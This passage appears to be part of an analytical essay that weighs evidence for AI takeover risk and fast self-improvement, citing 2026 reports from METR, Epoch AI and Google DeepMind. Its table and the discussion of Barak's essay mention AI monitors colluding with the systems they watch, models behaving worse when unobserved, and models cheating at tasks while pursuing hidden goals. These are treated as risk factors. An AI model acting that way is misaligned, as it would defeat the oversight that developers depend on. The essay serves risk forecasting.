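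So Yudkowsky and Soares are partly right. Bad behaviour can be strong evidence while good behaviour is weak evidence, provided that bad behaviour was unlikely. But if bad behaviour would raise the estimate of risk, good behaviour must lower it at least slightly. Someone who can't name any observation that would lower their total therefore can't treat any observation as support for it.

The same standard applies to critics such as Barnett and colleagues. They say every item on the list of bad behaviour fits "human drives" better than alien ones, so they should be able to say what alien behaviour would look like and how much it would worry them. Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligent human might also be dangerous, so the distinction between human and alien drives may matter less than both sides suppose. Even a complete refutation of the book would mainly lower the estimated risk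 of takeover. The case for gradual erosion doesn't depend on alien preferences, so it would remain about as strong as before.

### Observations that would lower the estimate

An estimate should therefore come with a list of things that would lower it. The list below covers the weight of F and the conditional risk in each branch. The opposite of any item would raise the estimate.

| What the observation would lower | Observation |
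|---|---|
| Weight of F | AI does most of the work of AI research for several years, but overall progress doesn't speed up |
| Weight of F | Several companies stay within a few months of one another |
| Risk in F | Misaligned behaviour becomes rarer as models become more capable, including when they have no sign that anyone is watching |
| Risk in F | AI monitors keep reporting other AI systems and don't collude with them |
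| Risk in not-F | Governments or companies take decisions back from AI without losing out to rivals |
| Risk in not-F | People's share of national income holds up long after AI can do most jobs |

Barak's essay supports both items on the risk in F. He describes current misalignment as "bounded", meaning that a model may misread a task or cheat at it but doesn't pretend to do it while pursuing an unrelated goal. As long as that holds, developers can use AI to monitor AI. He expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AI does more of the work of building its successors, because staying exactly level would be a strange coincidence.

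The first item needs a good measure of progress. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, so a loop that stayed at its present strength would count against F. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, apparently because of reasoning models. A single new technique can cause such acceleration without any loop, so acceleration alone is only moderate evidence for F. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, looks at research progress more directly in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026). In August, it saw no appreciable acceleration yet in the public record of algorithmic improvements.

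Evidence from inside the companies in late 2026 is mixed. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. AI wrote over 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human work, according to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). The company's index of Gemini's abilities had risen somewhat faster since April, but the difference was not statistically significant. These findings should lower the weight of F. In November, the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that self-improvement was driving the recent leap in its models' abilities (Mathur, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*, 2026). His statement should raise the weight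 of F, but probably by less, since he gave no details and also credited investments from six or seven months earlier, according to Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad*. A METR study that month provides stronger evidence for F. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* quotes this finding and notes the sceptics' reply that Anthropic's spending on computing power was growing even faster.

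This evidence might change the total very little. Suppose the October report is twice as likely in not-F as in F, Kavukcuoglu's remark is one and a half times as likely in F, and the Anthropic finding is twice as likely in F. These ratios are invented, and treating the three as separate pieces of evidence is generous, since two come from the same company. The weight of F would go from 0.30 to 0.18, then 0.24, then 0.39, and the total would go from 36% to 34%, then 35%, then 38%.

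F also requires one project to be well ahead, and the Google news counts against that. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis dropped Google DeepMind from the top group of AI developers, but by November DeepMind's new models were competing at the top again. If self-improvement lets a company catch up within months, takeoff may be fast without being concentrated in one project. That outcome falls under not-F, so Kavukcuoglu's remark could leave the weight of F unchanged and raise the risk in not-F instead.
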